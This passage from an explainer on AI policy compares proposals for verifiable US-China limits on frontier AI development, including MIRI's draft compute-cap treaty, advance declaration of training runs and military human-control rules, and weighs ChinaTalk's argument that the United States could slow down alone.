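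Whether a rule can be verified also depends on how much access states allow. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology if governments have the political will. A rule that satellites cannot check in 2026 might be checkable in a few years with better devices, or immediately with resident inspectors, so it would be a mistake to leave it out of an agreement permanently.

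Whether a rule can be verified also depends on its wording. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from both countries and elsewhere, examines how governments can turn broad aims into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, they could replace "this model is safe" with "this server is running the model that passed these tests." Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* adds that some verification tools work for only one claim, so engineers need governments to tell them which claims matter most. If governments wait for the tools before choosing their rules, engineers may not build the tools those rules need.

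### The proposals compared

The most detailed proposal for a halt is MIRI's 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The United States and China would lead a coalition with three levels of control on training:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is prohibited.
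- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the coalition has to approve and monitor the run.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no approval.

These limits are low. The draft estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody could legally train it again, although people could keep running the existing model. MIRI chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous model.

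The draft also prohibits concentrations of more than 16 H100e outside monitored sites. This is probably its best rule for verifiers, because inspectors who find an unregistered cluster of 1,000 chips can establish a violation without working out what the chips were doing. At a third of their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about 22 days to reach 10²² FLOP and almost six years to reach 10²⁴. The rule is weaker against a state that connects 100 such groups in separate buildings, since each building would appear to be within the limit. With no loss of efficiency, the groups could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 22 days, though slow connections would make the real time longer.

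MIRI's draft agreement limits research because better algorithms would otherwise weaken its training cap. This is a good argument against prohibiting only what can be verified. Suppose a research ban that many people evaded still slowed algorithmic progress from 3x a year to 1.5x. After three years, the computing needed for a given ability would have fallen by a factor of 3.4 instead of 27, so the training cap would stay useful for longer. Some violations of the research ban could also be detected indirectly. Inspectors would check that permitted medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, and an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of prohibited research.

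The drawbacks are large. MIRI admits that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI abilities, ending the American lead, imposing costs on industry and risking leaks of secrets through inspections. It also says the political will does not yet exist, and suggests starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

Other proposals in 2026 focused on AI systems that do AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest that governments first define thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. If companies passed one, governments would give them incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. They are not sure that the benefits of such a slowdown would outweigh its costs. In the meantime, they want more disclosure. They describe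 a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models used only internally.

A limit on automated research targets the worrying activity more directly than a cap on chips, but outsiders can see much less of that activity because it looks like any other inference. Amodei's proposal for independent evaluators inside laboratories, with the access of an employee, would help a government check its own companies, but China has no equivalent. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* explains that a Chinese safety framework lists self-improving models as a risk, but the framework is only guidance, and Chinese rules do not give an independent evaluator a continuing role during development. A limit agreed between the two countries would need something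 close to AI Frontiers' whole-lab inspections.

American and Chinese security experts made narrower proposals in September 2026, in *Advancing human control of military AI*, published by Brookings, a US think-tank. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposes a ban on AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons, a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. A Reuters report on the proposals, carried by The Straits Times as *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, mentions no limits on AI development and says neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

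An outsider could verify compliance with almost none of these military rules, because the software involved is among either country's most secret. A state might follow most of them anyway, to avoid an accidental war. The hotline is easy to check, since each side knows whether the other answered. But Chinese officials refused American calls during the dispute over a suspected spy balloon in February 2023, so a working line may not be much use in a crisis.

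War on the Rocks considers a rule that is stricter than a hotline but looser than a cap on training runs. States would have to declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it, but could make the run as large as they liked. The rule would reduce the risk of surprise without asking either country to stop. It would still require a search for undeclared runs, and the leading country might refuse if it expected its lead to become permanent.

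| Rule | What a verifier could see | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 16 H100e outside monitored sites | Any large unregistered cluster, whatever it is doing | Small groups in separate buildings |
| No training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Long runs on many chips at monitored sites | Runs at hidden sites, and new uses of existing models |
| No research towards superintelligence | Unfamiliar methods in declared runs, interviews, whistleblowers | Ideas and small experiments |
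| Less automated AI research above a risk threshold | Logs and code, if inspectors work inside the laboratory | Nearly everything, if they do not |
| Declaration of large runs in advance | Whether known sites match their declarations | Runs at hidden sites |
| Human control of nuclear weapons and of cyberattacks on nuclear command | Very little before an incident | Nearly everything |

The first two rows are the best candidates for an agreement that depends on verification, and the last is the best for one that doesn't. Even the latter may be too ambitious for the current talks. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues against treating the new dialogue as an arms control negotiation, and says that even agreed red lines on cyber operations and biosecurity are more than the next phase can deliver.

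### Could the United States slow down alone?

In December 2026 ChinaTalk argued that the United States could slow AI development without an agreement and probably keep its lead. If so, Sacks's objection that the United States cannot check a Chinese promise would matter less.

The argument depends on how much Chinese companies gain from following American ones. They distil American models, copy proven methods, and buy training data after it has become cheaper. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. If American companies held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have six months' less new material to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

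Giving up computing might also shrink the American lead in AI less than it seems. ChinaTalk cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months before accounting for distillation. Each step in ability takes a multiple of the previous amount of computing, so the 16-fold advantage amounts to four doublings, each worth a little over three months. If American companies gave up half of their computing, they would lose one doubling, or a little over three months of their lead. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing or on automated research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

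This is a reasonable argument for a modest slowdown but a much weaker one for a halt. Suppose the lead is seven months. If the United States worked at half speed and China kept its present speed, China would catch up in 14 months, or in 28 if losing the benefits of drafting also cut its speed by a quarter. If the United States stopped completely and China did not slow, China would catch up in seven. MIRI's draft similarly estimates that an American pause would buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The online explainer *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) also concludes that a unilateral slowdown does not work, while noting a poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

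The value of drafting is also uncertain, and may already be changing. ChinaTalk reports that American companies now hide their models' full reasoning, and that Anthropic's early evidence suggests this has cut the data harvested through distillation by 90% to 99%. If that lasted, Chinese companies would fall further behind at first, but an American slowdown would then hold them back less. Much of the most useful data is code, though, which customers can still see and Chinese companies can test themselves.

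The United States would also need verification if it slowed down without an agreement. It would have to check that its own companies were slowing down, which is easier than checking foreign companies because it can compel its own to hand over records. It would also have to know how far behind China was. Its estimates of China's computing power are very rough, and its testers can only examine models that Chinese companies have made available. If a Chinese company had a much better model that it used only internally, the United States could lose its lead without noticing. And if the United States had slowed down because nobody could control the next generation of AI, a Chinese company that built it a year later would create the same danger.
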